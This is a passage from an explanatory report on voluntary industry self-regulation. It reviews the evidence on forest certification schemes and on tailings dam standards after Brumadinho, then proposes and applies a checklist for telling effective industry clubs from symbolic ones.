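An FSC certificate lasts five years, and outside auditors check the forest every year. The forest owner chooses and pays the auditing firm, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's old audit system. In Sweden, the bodies that accredit FSC and PEFC auditors also inspect a random selection of certified forests, which is a partial safeguard. A Swedish owner who breaks the rules has up to three months to correct a serious fault and up to twelve for a minor one, and loses the certificate if the fault remains.

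### How competition changed the standards

The SFI originally let companies report on themselves. It has since separated from the trade association, given environmental and social interests seats on its board, and required outside audits for certification. These changes brought it much closer to the FSC, whose label retailers and campaigners often preferred.

*Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests* (Heilmayr and Lambin, 2016) describes a similar rivalry in Chile between CERTFOR and the FSC. Early outside reviews found that CERTFOR protected natural forests only weakly, but its final standard for plantations clearly limited clearing of natural forest. Heilmayr and Lambin think competition from the FSC may have strengthened it. The country's two largest forestry companies, Arauco and CMPC, first supported CERTFOR as an alternative to the FSC, then sought FSC certification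 as well when environmental groups kept criticising CERTFOR.

In Sweden, the FSC at first concentrated on large companies and PEFC on small private owners. Both now certify holdings of almost any size, and their requirements are very similar. Both require owners to leave at least ten trees and three high stumps on each hectare they fell, but most ecological research suggests that threatened species need much more. A strict scheme that competes with a lax one has a reason to relax its rules, because owners can switch.

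### Certified forests and uncertified ones

The most favourable evidence comes from wildlife. In *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024) paired seven FSC-certified logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo with the nearest similar uncertified ones. They placed cameras at 474 points on a regular grid and identified 55 mammal species in nearly 1.3 million photographs.

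The cameras recorded mammals 1.5 times as often in the certified concessions as in the uncertified ones. The rate was 2.7 times as high for animals over 100 kilograms, 2.5 times for those between 30 and 100, and 3.5 times for those between 10 and 30, with no difference below 10 kilograms. Hunters prefer large animals, whose populations recover slowly, so we would expect this pattern if certification reduced hunting. The field teams also found fewer snares, cartridges and hunting camps in the certified concessions. FSC-certified companies close old logging roads, ban the transport of wild meat, supply workers with other meat and pay for ranger patrols.

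The researchers had no data from before certification, so the certified concessions may already have had more large animals. The gap may also partly reflect movement between concessions. Zwerts and colleagues point out that forest elephants roam widely and avoid dangerous places. An elephant that moves from an uncertified concession to a certified one widens the gap without increasing the total number of elephants.

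*Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) used data from before certification. It compared 67 villages in or beside four FSC-certified concessions in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, with 33 similar villages in uncertified concessions. Most of the companies completed certification around 2006. The researchers subtracted each village's forest loss between 2006 and 2008 from its loss between 2000 and 2006, then compared the two groups.

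Suppose forest covers 70 percent of a certified village in 2000, 64 percent in 2006 and 66 percent in 2008. Its score is the first period's loss minus the second's, or 6 − (−2) = 8. A similar uncertified village that goes from 70 percent to 64 and then to 61 scores 6 − 3 = 3. The estimated effect of certification is the difference, 5 points, which is close to the study's actual estimate of 4.97. That estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.7 points to a gain of about 10.7.

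The formula has a weakness because it subtracts forest loss over two years from loss over six. A village that steadily loses 2 points a year scores 12 − 4 = 8, and one that steadily loses 1 point a year scores 6 − 2 = 4. If only the first village is certified, the method attributes the 4-point difference to certification, although neither village's rate of loss has changed. The researchers matched villages on terrain, poverty, distance to markets and similar features, but not on how fast they had been losing forest. The result is also less certain than the number of villages suggests, because the 67 villages depend on the decisions of only four companies.

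The study also found benefits for people. Certified villages became less likely than the matched villages to report air pollution (by 31 percentage points), respiratory infections (32 points) and reliance on firewood (33 points). But logging opened more gaps inside the certified forests, about 4 square kilometres more per village, and the study found no significant effect on fires or on the area of undisturbed forest.

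*Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) studied Mexico, which had the third-highest number of FSC certifications in the developing world. It matched certified forests with similar uncertified ones, compared how deforestation changed in each, and found no statistically significant effect of certification across different periods and subgroups. The 2015 working paper version noted that certification might still have improved how communities managed their forests.

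### Why the results differ

Selection bias tends to make certification look more effective than it is, because a forest that is already well run needs few changes to earn a certificate. In their working paper, Blackman and colleagues found only six studies of environmental effects that tried to correct for this bias, and only the Indonesian one used data from more than one date. Studies without this correction, and those from the United States, generally reported larger benefits.

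The faults that auditors tell owners to correct give some idea of how much certification requires. An earlier study by Blackman and others examined more than 1,000 correction orders to 35 Mexican forests. Most concerned minor procedures, and they dealt more often with social, economic and legal matters than with conditions in the forest. Research in Bolivia found much the same. But a study of 129 certified forests in 21 countries found that most orders required real changes on the ground. Correction orders don't show whether owners would have made the changes anyway.

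The measured effect of certification also depends on which outcome researchers choose. The FSC allows logging and tries to limit the damage, so a certified company may protect gorillas from hunters without changing the forest area that satellites detect. Mexico also had less deforestation left to prevent, because the national rate had slowed considerably after 2000. Chilean companies in the certification schemes and the related agreement had been losing natural forest at 1.83 percent a year, more than twice the rate for central Chile as a whole, so those schemes had much more room to show an effect.

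Demand from buyers also varies. American campaigners urged shoppers to buy only FSC-certified Chilean wood, and the retailer Home Depot helped bring them and Chilean exporters together. Swedish owners receive a modest premium. One large forest company there paid 10 kronor (about €1.10) extra per cubic metre in some regions for wood with either certificate. At that rate, an owner must sell roughly 190 cubic metres a year to cover an annual fee of 1,925 kronor, the average fifteen owners reported in a survey. Owners who leave too few trees standing earn the same premium unless an auditor notices.

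### Chile's three schemes

Heilmayr and Lambin's study is the most direct test of whether it matters who writes the standard. In the late twentieth century, Chilean companies were replacing natural forests with pine and eucalyptus plantations. Between 1986 and 2011, owners of the properties studied converted 38 percent of their natural forest.

Three schemes were meant to stop this. Most companies that joined the FSC early worked with environmental groups to write its Chilean standard. The trade association developed CERTFOR with several government-linked agencies, without environmental groups. The third scheme, the Joint Solutions Project, came out of a campaign by the environmental group ForestEthics, which advertised against Chilean timber in the New York Times in 2002. The next year, Arauco and CMPC signed an agreement with Home Depot and ten environmental groups not to clear natural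 forest on their land. MASISA, another company, made a similar agreement in 2007.

The researchers matched properties under each scheme with similar properties under none, and compared how the annual rate of conversion changed between 1986–2001 and 2001–2011. The average rate in the first period was 2.35 percent of natural forest a year. A negative number in the table means the scheme reduced conversion.

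| Scheme covering the property | Estimated effect, in percentage points a year | 95 percent margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| FSC only | −0.870 | ±0.373 |
| Joint Solutions Project only | −0.508 | ±0.304 |
| CERTFOR only | No significant effect | – |
| Any of the three | −0.338 | ±0.294 |

Heilmayr and Lambin also compared the schemes with each other, because a significant result for one scheme and not for another does not prove that the two differ. The FSC reduced conversion more than CERTFOR did in all three versions of their analysis. The Joint Solutions Project also did better than CERTFOR. The FSC's lead over the Joint Solutions Project was less certain, because it weakened when they allowed for neighbouring properties influencing each other.

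The overall effect was small. Together, the three schemes prevented the conversion of about 3,800 hectares, compared with the 124,000 that owners converted between 1986 and 2011. The combined estimate was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.17) once the researchers allowed for properties owned by the same company behaving alike. All the schemes had promised to end conversion entirely. But the second period includes several years before most companies joined, which makes the schemes look weaker than they were.

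The wording of the ban on new conversion cannot explain why the FSC did better, because all three schemes used roughly similar terms and called for outside monitoring. But only the FSC also restricted certification of plantations that had replaced natural forest, with a 1994 cutoff. That rule penalised companies for past clearing and probably also kept out some of those most likely to clear more.

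Differences between the companies may explain part of the gap. Those that joined the FSC early were willing to work with environmental groups and wanted to sell wood on its environmental merits, and their land already had lower rates of conversion. Difference-in-differences accounts for a constant difference in conversion rates, but not for a company that joined the FSC because it had already decided to stop clearing. With only one period of data from before the schemes began, the researchers could not check whether conversion rates were following parallel trends beforehand.

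Another result suggests that the companies mattered. In most versions of the analysis, properties under both the FSC and the Joint Solutions Project did worse than those under the FSC alone. Heilmayr and Lambin suggest that the schemes may have interfered with each other. It seems at least as likely that the gap reflects differences between the companies that owned the properties, since environmental groups had chosen the Joint Solutions companies as the ones most in need of reform.

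Firms with high rates of clearing were especially likely to be in the Joint Solutions Project, because outsiders had targeted them and threatened their sales. A club that waits for volunteers can't bring in the industry's worst performers this way.

### Sweden and the United States

Swedish data allow a second comparison between an FSC standard and an industry-backed one. The Swedish Forest Agency inspects a random sample of sites before and after felling. Researchers telephoned the owners to ask whether they held a certificate, and obtained usable answers for 763 sites. Owners damaged or removed some of the habitat they were supposed to protect at 62 percent of certified sites and 66 percent of uncertified ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared after the researchers adjusted for region, year and the owners' characteristics.

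There was damage at 40 of 53 FSC sites and 42 of 75 PEFC sites, but the adjusted figures showed no difference between the schemes. The groups are small, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Both standards also largely repeated what Swedish forestry law already required on this point, so neither scheme could add much. Blackman and colleagues' review cites a 2015 study by Nordén and others that found no effect of either scheme on compliance with the law.

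None of the six studies in the review that accounted for selection bias covered the SFI, the industry programme that started in the United States, so they can't be used to compare it with the FSC. The American studies the review describes found stronger biodiversity practices among owners certified by either scheme, and more careful logging where the timber went to an SFI-certified mill. These findings don't show what the owners would have done without certification.

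Chile is therefore the only one of these comparisons in which the scheme that outsiders helped to write clearly did better. This supports giving outsiders a share in writing a standard, but the better result may instead reflect the kind of company willing to accept their influence, and Heilmayr and Lambin do not claim that collaboration caused it. Arauco and CMPC sought FSC certification after adopting CERTFOR, so a researcher could hold the company constant by comparing clearing on the same land before and after the switch. However, both companies had already promised in 2003 to stop clearing, so the FSC may have had little left to change.

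## Mining codes and the tailings standard written after Brumadinho

In January 2019 a mine-waste dam at Brumadinho in Brazil collapsed and killed 272 people, a few months after an outside auditor had declared it stable. Mining companies, investors and the United Nations responded with a stricter code, and community representatives and environmental groups commented on it while it was being written. By the code's last deadline, in August 2025, the large companies that had promised to follow it reported that two-thirds of their dams fully complied. The institute meant to check such claims was still developing its audit procedures in 2026, and nobody yet knows whether the code has prevented a failure.

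### Dams that hold mine waste

Tailings are what remains after a mine crushes its ore and takes out the metal, usually a slurry of fine rock, water and leftover chemicals. Mines produce about 13 billion tonnes a year, according to *Re-imagining tailings* by Cartwright, Chavez Matus and colleagues, and store most of it behind dams. Companies usually raise these dams in stages as the waste accumulates. The dams must hold indefinitely, long after the mine stops earning money to maintain them.

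The cheapest way to raise a dam is the upstream method, in which each new section of wall rests partly on tailings that the mine deposited earlier. If that material is loose and wet, it can suddenly lose its strength and flow like a liquid.

### The codes before 2019

Gold mines use cyanide to dissolve gold from ore. In 2000 a tailings dam at Baia Mare in Romania spilled cyanide into rivers that feed the Danube. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and an industry body then convened the committee that wrote the International Cyanide Management Code. An outside auditor checks each participating mine every three years, and the code's institute publishes a summary, but the mine hires the auditor. The code covers how mines transport, store and handle cyanide. It doesn't cover how mines design and build tailings dams, although a dam failure prompted the code.

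The Mining Association of Canada introduced its Towards Sustainable Mining program in 2004. Members score their own sites every year, and an outside verifier checks the scores every three years. According to the Chamber of Mines of the Philippines' *Protocols*, the indicators measure the quality of a site's management systems as well as its performance. The tailings indicators mainly covered matters such as whether the site had a manual and a responsible manager.

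The International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), an association of large mining companies, adopted ten broad principles in 2003. Members had to report every year and obtain third-party assurance under a procedure dating from 2008, according to FIDH's *The International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM)*. But *ICMM updates responsible mining principles* reports that ICMM did not require validation at each site until it revised the principles in February 2020, a year after Brumadinho. The new checks combine self-assessment with outside assessment and cover about 650 operations that produce a quarter of the world's metal by value.

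### Mount Polley and Samarco

Two large dams failed while these codes were in force. In August 2014 the dam at the Mount Polley copper and gold mine in British Columbia released about 25 million cubic metres of water and tailings into nearby lakes and streams. Nobody died. An expert panel traced the failure to a layer of weak clay under the dam that the designers had not allowed for. It recommended that the province require every company with a tailings dam to join the Canadian association or follow an equivalent programme.

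It is unclear how far Towards Sustainable Mining applied to Imperial Metals, which owned the Mount Polley mine, so the dam failure there is weak evidence that members ignored the code. The code might not have prevented the failure anyway, because a review of management systems is unlikely to find clay beneath a dam. WANO's reviews of Fukushima Daiichi had a similar gap.

In November 2015 the Fundão dam at Samarco, an iron ore company in Brazil, collapsed and killed 19 people. BHP, an ICMM member, and Vale, a Brazilian company, each owned half of Samarco, which had its own management. A club that binds parent companies may have little influence over a joint venture like Samarco. The standard written after Brumadinho lists joint ventures among the operators it is meant for.

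### How an auditor passed the dam at Brumadinho

Vale's Córrego do Feijão dam was built by the upstream method and no longer received waste. When it failed on January 25, 2019, about 12 million cubic metres of tailings ran through Vale's offices and staff buildings, then through houses, farms and roads.

The Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had declared the dam stable in 2018. Its engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09, meaning the dam's strength exceeded the load on it by only 9 percent. Engineers commonly aim for 1.3. According to Brazilian prosecutors, Vale had dropped an earlier consultancy whose calculations did not support declaring the dam stable, and TÜV SÜD signed the declaration although it knew of the danger. The prosecutors charged sixteen people from the two companies with homicide in January 2020. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse.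 The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale of obtaining fraudulent stability certificates. Vale denied this and later paid $55.9 million to settle.

If the prosecutors are right, the audit failed because the audited company chose and paid its auditor, which is the problem the Gujarat experiment addressed. *From Voluntary to Binding* (2026), a study by the sustainability think tank IISD, notes that major dams have repeatedly failed after international auditors cleared them.

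### Who wrote the new standard

UNEP, ICMM and the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-backed network of investors, convened the review that produced the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management. An expert panel wrote the text with advice from a group drawn from several interests. The public could comment for six weeks at the end of 2019, and the review team held 21 workshops, according to UNEP's *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* (2020).

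ICMM was both a convener and the representative of the companies that would have to comply. *International Council on Mining and Metals response* (2020), its comments on the draft, named "very substantive core issues" that the panel had to address before ICMM would endorse the standard. UNEP could encourage governments to adopt the standard, and PRI could encourage investors to demand it, but only ICMM could make it a condition of membership for many of the largest mining companies. Outsiders therefore had less power here than in the Forest Stewardship Council.

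The standard appeared in August 2020, with 15 principles and 77 requirements. Its main provisions are these:

- A named senior manager, the accountable executive, answers for the safety of the company's dams. Each dam also has an engineer of record, who is responsible for its design, and a tailings engineer on the company's side.
- Independent experts review the dam at intervals throughout its life.
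- The company puts each dam into one of five classes, from low to extreme, according to the damage a failure would do. A dam is extreme if, for example, its failure would endanger more than 1,000 people. The class says nothing about how likely the dam is to fail.
- The company must involve people living nearby, prepare for emergencies with them and publish information about each dam.

### What campaigners wanted

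Earthworks, an environmental group that advised the review, thought the resulting standard did not go far enough, according to North of 60 Mining News' *New standards raise tailings storage bar* (2020). Campaigners have their own guidelines, *Safety First*, which would ban new upstream dams and new dams directly above places where people live. Earthworks' *Greenwashing Mining’s Biggest Environmental Challenge* (2026) reports that 164 scientists, community groups, tribal governments and other organisations from 32 countries have endorsed them.

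The industry standard does not ban upstream dams. IISD explains that the drafters wanted a text that would suit every region, and that upstream dams may be adequate in dry climates. Brazil has prohibited them.

The standard is also less strict for existing dams. If the engineer of record finds that a company cannot feasibly upgrade an old dam to the extreme criteria, and a reviewer has examined that finding, the accountable executive can approve other measures to reduce the risk (Adams, 2020, *A global, standard approach to tailings, finally!*). This may be unavoidable, because nobody can rebuild every old dam. But it leaves the company to decide about the dams that people already live below.

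On Indigenous land, the tailings standard requires a company to "work to obtain and maintain" the people's free, prior and informed consent, according to the text reproduced on Dam Toolbox, an engineering reference site. A company that tries to get consent and fails could still claim to have met that requirement.

### What members reported

ICMM's members promised to make dams in the two most dangerous classes conform to the standard by August 5, 2023, and all others by August 5, 2025. The table shows the conformance they reported as of the second date, according to CIM Magazine's *ICMM reports two thirds of tailings facilities now in full conformance*.

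| Class of dam | Deadline | Share in full conformance, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme or very high | August 2023 | Over 80% |
| High, significant or low | August 2025 | 53% to 65%, depending on the class |
| All 836 dams | – | 67% |

Members had published the status of their dams on time, but about 276 dams still fell short of the standard. In 2023 members had 238 dams in the two most dangerous classes, according to the Church of England, whose pension fund helped lead an investor campaign on tailings. If that number has changed little, up to 47 of these dams still failed to meet at least one requirement two years after their deadline.

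The 67 percent is hard to interpret because it is a share of dams rather than of requirements met. A dam that meets 76 of the 77 requirements falls into the same category as one that meets 20, and the missing item could be a survey of local residents or a buttress needed to keep the wall standing. The companies' disclosures give more detail. Freeport-McMoRan reported full conformance at all its relevant dams, while Rio Tinto said it had a "few outstanding items", according to Bulbulia (2025), in *Rio Tinto reports progress in achieving global tailings management standard conformance*.

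The figures could also overstate conformance. According to Resources Review, ICMM itself wrote the 219 criteria that both companies and outside assessors use to judge conformance. Ed Toms, who runs the new oversight institute, told CIM Magazine that auditors currently interpret the standard differently. Two dams with the same rating may therefore not be equally well managed.

ICMM's director of data, Emma Gagen, said the standard sets "a very high bar" and that members cannot work on every requirement at once. Members did better on the most dangerous dams, which supports her account, since a company interested only in its headline figure would have started with the easiest dams. The admission that a third of dams fell short also makes the figures more credible than a claim of complete success would have been. But ICMM set the deadline itself, and many members missed it.

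### Dams outside the club

Nobody has a complete register of the world's tailings dams. ICMM's 836 would be less than a quarter of the total even if there were only 3,500, one of the lower estimates in common use. Brazil alone had registered more than 900 by April 2025, though ICMM members own some of those.

Investors have tried to get more companies to adopt the standard. The Church of England reported that companies committed to it made up about 52 percent of listed mining companies by market value, or 64 percent including those that were reviewing it or following the Canadian programme. The church's pension fund also published the names of 126 smaller companies that had not confirmed they would adopt it. This puts pressure on companies that ICMM cannot reach, but only if their shareholders care. It does not affect private and state-owned companies, or dams whose owners have gone bankrupt.

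ICMM and three other organisations are also merging their general mining codes into one, with three levels of performance. The lowest, "towards good practice", lets smaller companies join and improve gradually, according to Mining Weekly's *ICMM confirms progress with CMSI, expects board appointments in early 2026*. Broader membership could improve safety by covering more of the sites that are dangerous, provided that companies don't stay at the lowest level.

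### The oversight institute in 2026

The standard's three conveners founded the Global Tailings Management Institute in January 2025, more than four years after the standard appeared. It is based in South Africa and is meant to oversee independent auditors who will certify dams. The institute's board has members from mining companies, Indigenous peoples, affected communities, investors, insurers, workers and regulators, IISD reports. The chair is Mark Cutifani, a former chief executive of the mining company Anglo American, and the deputy chair works for AECOM, an engineering consultancy, according to *Global Tailings Management Institute introduces inaugural board of directors*.

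Toms, also formerly of AECOM, became the institute's first chief executive in February 2026. It still had to appoint auditors and invite companies to sign up, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Global tailings institute advances toward certification rollout with leadership changes*. It began work on its audit protocols in April. On November 2 it cancelled a workshop planned for November 8, where it was to report its progress and hear comments. Fourteen campaign groups, including Oxfam and Public Citizen, then published an open letter, Earthworks' *Civil Society Calls for Transparency and Independence* (2026), asking for a timetable and an explanation, and for the institute to write its independence from the industry into its rules.

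The institute could be strict even if its leaders come from mining, as INPO is with a board dominated by chief executives of nuclear utilities. But INPO is backed by a regulator that can close plants, whereas the institute will deal with companies in dozens of countries. The institute plans to appoint and train the auditors itself, which should stop mines from hiring any auditor they like. If mines can still choose their auditor from the approved list and pay for the audit, much of the problem at Brumadinho will remain.

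### Whether dams have become safer

Cartwright and colleagues, who work for ICMM, report that more than 250 tailings dam failures have been recorded since 1915 and that over half of the total volume has been released since 2000. The number and size of dams have grown, and early records probably miss many failures, so these totals do not show that dams have become more likely to fail. They also do not separate out the years after 2020, when companies began to apply the standard.

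Dams have kept failing since then. One collapsed at Jagersfontein in South Africa in 2022, and another at a Chinese-owned copper operation in Zambia in 2025. Neither owner belonged to ICMM, but most dams belong to non-members, so these two cases are weak evidence that members are safer. Years without a failure at a member's dam would not settle the question either, because dam failures, like reactor meltdowns, are rare.

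The evidence for the older codes is no better. No published study seems to compare cyanide spills at certified gold mines with spills at similar uncertified ones. Certified mines' audit summaries are public, but a researcher would also need reliable spill records from mines outside the code, many of which are in countries with weak regulators.

ICMM can show that companies have changed their procedures. BHP has standardised the roles of its dam engineers and reviewers. In Chile, the Minera Centinela copper mine and the local authorities rehearsed a flood with more than 400 residents. Such a drill could save lives even though it doesn't make the dam stronger. These examples come from ICMM, which naturally chose good ones.

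Brazil's mining regulator also used the standard as a technical reference for new rules in 2022, and officials there told IISD that its effect on their regulations had been "huge". The American government largely copied offshore drilling's voluntary code into law, whereas Brazil went further than the standard by banning upstream dams. Companies certified under the standard must still follow every Brazilian rule.

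Researchers could learn more without waiting for dams to fail by using satellites to measure how much dams move. Dams in the "very high" class had to comply by 2023, while similar dams just below the boundary had until 2025. If the standard improves maintenance, dams just above the boundary should have had fewer warning signs, such as unusual movement, than those just below it between the two deadlines. The comparison would fail if companies had put borderline dams in the lower class to gain time, so researchers would first have to check whether suspiciously many dams sit just below the boundary.

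## A checklist for telling effective clubs from symbolic ones

It can take decades to see whether a club's members have fewer disasters, but the cases from the five industries suggest eight conditions that an outsider can check much sooner. For each condition, the table gives a question to ask and a sign that the club fails to meet it. The last column rates the evidence that the condition makes members safer.

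| Condition | Question to ask | Sign of failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Do figures that members can't easily shape show whether they are getting safer? | The club counts meetings and signatures, or measures a different hazard | Fair |
| Inspection | Could the inspectors recognise a serious fault, and may they look everywhere? | Auditors mostly read documents, or have never visited the most dangerous sites | Weak |
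| Penalty | What did the last member that fell short lose? | Nobody can name such a member | Fair |
| Regulator | Would a public authority stop a member that ignored the club? | The regulator does less because the club exists | Good |
| Shared fate | Would one member's accident cost the others a lot, and do they act as if it would? | Some members have little to lose | Weak |
| Coverage | How much of the industry's danger lies with members? | The club reports how many firms have joined, but not how dangerous the others are | Fair |
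| Payoff | Does following the code save or earn a member money? | Members put off the costly requirements | Weak |
| Independence | Who can block a stricter rule, and who chooses and pays the auditor? | The members do both | Fair |

### Measurement and inspection

The best evidence that accurate measurement helps comes from the Gujarat experiment, in which plants polluted less after their auditors began to report honestly. American chemical plants had to report their emissions publicly, but Responsible Care's members cut theirs no faster than similar firms. Accurate figures seem to help mainly when someone acts on them. They must also cover the right hazard, since BP's reported injuries and spills fell sharply in the years before the Deepwater Horizon blowout. Pollution is much easier to measure than the risk of an explosion, so the evidence is no better than fair.

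The strongest evidence for skilled inspectors comes from INPO, whose reviewers identified weak management at Peach Bottom more than two years before the NRC closed the plant. INPO's reviews did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse, which weakens the case. WANO's reviewers largely ignored plant design before the Fukushima accident, so another useful question is what a club's inspectors may not examine. Inspectors can clearly find faults, but no study has shown how many accidents this prevents.

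### Penalties and the regulator

In Lenox and Nash's comparison of four American programmes, those that had expelled members did not attract dirtier firms, while the others did. This is fair evidence that penalties affect who joins, but there is less evidence that they change what members do. Responsible Care may have reduced accidents without expelling anyone, and Peach Bottom's managers did little after INPO gave the plant its lowest rating.

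Of the eight conditions, the need for a regulator has the widest support. The NRC could close Peach Bottom when INPO could not, and the Gujarat regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) reviewed research on voluntary programmes around the world and concluded that they work best when compulsory rules look likely. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had announced plans to regulate most of the chemicals in its 33/50 programme before launching it. Releases then fell more in states with strong environmental groups, perhaps because firms there thought regulation more likely.

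A regulator's power does not help if the regulator uses it for the wrong purpose. In Japan, for example, the regulator's penalties led TEPCO to improve its paperwork but not its protection against tsunamis.

A voluntary programme can also make a regulator less watchful. The EPA promised members of 33/50 no special treatment, yet Potoski and Prakash cite a finding that its inspections of them fell by 6.6 percent while those of other firms rose by 8 percent. In another EPA programme, plants promised to find and report their own violations. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) quotes Toffel and Short's finding that regulators then watched these plants less and that the plants had fewer accidental toxic releases on average. But the evidence for both effects was strong only at plants that already had clean records. A regulator that relaxed its checks on every member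 would therefore also relax them on some plants that had not improved. Short and Toffel later concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement that deters firms from breaking the law.

### Shared fate and coverage

American nuclear utilities believed that another accident could ruin them all, and they gave INPO more authority over them than other industries have given their clubs. Chemical companies also lost market value after each other's accidents in the years following Bhopal, but they created a club with no real penalties. A shared fate may be better at explaining why firms start a club than whether the club works. Firms may also share that fate very unequally, as a reactor start-up and a utility with a large fleet do.

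Coverage matters partly because a club can't inspect mines its members don't own, and ICMM's members own less than a quarter of the world's tailings dams. Potoski and Prakash describe an Indian scheme, the Green Rating Project, that reduced pollution at the country's dirtiest large pulp and paper mills but not at its cleanest. But the FSC reduced forest clearing in Chile even though its rules excluded many of the companies that had cleared the most.

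Complete coverage also has a drawback for the club, because customers can no longer use membership to tell which firms are better. Potoski and Prakash mention the American green-building label LEED, which solves this by grading buildings from Certified to Platinum. INPO also grades its members, but only insiders see the grades, so customers cannot use them.

### Payoff and independence

If Finger and Gamper-Rabindran are right, Responsible Care did better on accidents than on pollution because preventing accidents saves a company money. But firms may take safety measures that save them money even without a club. This condition is therefore mainly useful for estimating how large a penalty a club needs, which may be none if following its code saves firms money.

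Customers and investors may not reward members as a club's founders expect. Potoski and Prakash warn that investors may punish a chemical company for staying out of a club without rewarding those that join. Shoppers tell pollsters they favour green products more often than they buy them. A club that promises its members higher prices should be able to show what buyers actually pay.

Independence concerns both who audits the firms and who writes the standard. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that auditors are more honest when the audited firm does not choose or pay them, and the stability certificate for the dam at Brumadinho illustrates the danger when it does. The evidence on who writes the standard is thinner and comes mostly from Chile, where the FSC's rules worked better than the industry's CERTFOR scheme. INPO is the main counterexample, because its members' chief executives dominate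 its board and it is still the most intrusive of the clubs.

### How the clubs score

The scores below are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections. "Varies" means members answer to different regulators. An auditor that a member chooses and pays does not count as independent. The last column gives the best available answer on whether the club improved safety or, for forestry, protected natural forest.

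| Club | Measurement | Inspection | Penalty | Regulator | Shared fate | Coverage | Payoff | Independence | Did members do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Probably |
| WANO since 2011 | Partly | Partly | No | Varies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Not on pollution; perhaps on accidents |
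| Responsible Care since 2005 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No measurable gain from the audits |
| Offshore code while voluntary | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Unknown |
| Center for Offshore Safety and the federal rule | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Unclear |
| FSC in Chile | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes, modestly |
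| CERTFOR in Chile | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No measurable effect |
| Tailings standard | Partly | No | No | Varies | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Unknown |

INPO gets only "partly" for penalties because it had never suspended a member as of 2007, and outsiders don't know how much a poor rating adds to a plant's insurance premium. The tailings standard gets "no" for inspection because the institute that will oversee its auditors had not appointed any auditors when its first chief executive took over in 2026. The table omits Japan's JANSI because the published description of its powers dates from 2013.

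The table is too sensitive to single scores to show how much each condition matters. For example, independence is the only condition on which the two clubs with the best results, INPO and the FSC, both score higher than Responsible Care and CERTFOR. That pattern would disappear if INPO scored "no" on independence because chief executives sit on its board.

The nine rows also contain fewer than nine independent cases. Responsible Care and the offshore code each appear twice, WANO copied INPO, and the two Chilean schemes competed for the same companies. That leaves about five industries for estimating the weights of eight conditions, and many different sets of weights would fit them equally well. The conditions were drawn from these cases, so we should expect them to fit. Adding up the scores would also assume that the conditions matter equally and can make up for one another, but a strong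 shared fate probably can't make up for inspectors who never see the drilling rigs.

### What reviews of many programmes add

Research on larger numbers of programmes can partly make up for the shortage of cases, though most of it concerns pollution. In 2008 Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined earlier studies and found that participants in voluntary programmes improved no more than non-participants on average. That average could hide differences between good and bad programmes, so *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024) looked for them in 103 studies of 23 programmes. It found that programmes with more rigorous internal rules did more to improve participants' environmental and financial performance.

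This result supports the conditions on inspection and penalties, and it is less prone to hindsight bias than a checklist drawn from a few famous clubs. But 23 programmes is a small sample, and the 103 studies are not independent tests because some cover the same programme. Committed firms may also prefer programmes with strict rules. If so, some of the improvement attributed to those rules would have happened anyway, unless the original studies adjusted for this.

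Potoski and Prakash's theory gives a reason to expect strict rules to matter. They distinguish a club's standards, which set out what members must do, from its "swords", which are outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. A club with demanding standards but no swords attracts firms that want the label without the work. If the standards are lax, even strong swords only hold members to promises that change little. A strong club needs both, but this demands more of members, so fewer may join. Firms may also fear that the club will tighten its code once leaving has become difficult. Giving members a say in changes to the code would ease that fear but weaken the club's independence.

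Coglianese and Nash find the same trade-off in government programmes and call it the "participation paradox". The programmes that offer the greatest benefits demand the most of applicants and so attract the fewest members. The EPA's Performance Track, which gave environmental leaders public recognition and lighter regulation, had about 575 members at its peak in 2008, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible sites. Strict entry requirements did not guarantee good members either. The agency's inspector general found that some had more violations and toxic releases than their industry average.

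The same review found that even successful programmes had small effects. ISO 14001 is one of the better cases. Prakash and Potoski concluded in their book that its members on average pollute less and comply better with regulations, but Coglianese and Nash point out that the certified plants in that research were out of compliance for only about one week less than other plants.

Some apparent successes of self-regulation are due to legal requirements. Early studies credited the voluntary 33/50 program with large cuts in chemical companies' toxic releases, but the benefit vanished when Gamper-Rabindran excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals from the analysis. An international treaty was already forcing companies to phase out both.

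Reviews of product certification are just as cautious. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* found 37 relevant studies, of which 14 used methods likely to give credible results. Only six of the 14 found any benefit. Small samples could explain why some of the others found none, but the count doesn't justify assuming that a label works without evidence that it does.

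Potoski and Prakash conclude that no single design suits every club, so the checklist is better for finding a club's weakest point than for ranking clubs.

### A test on American stockbrokers

The checklist can be tested on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a case that did not shape it. FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Firms that trade securities for the public must generally belong to it, which makes it closer to a regulator than any club in the table. It also protects investors from dishonest brokers, rather than workers or neighbours from accidents.

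It does well on most of the conditions:

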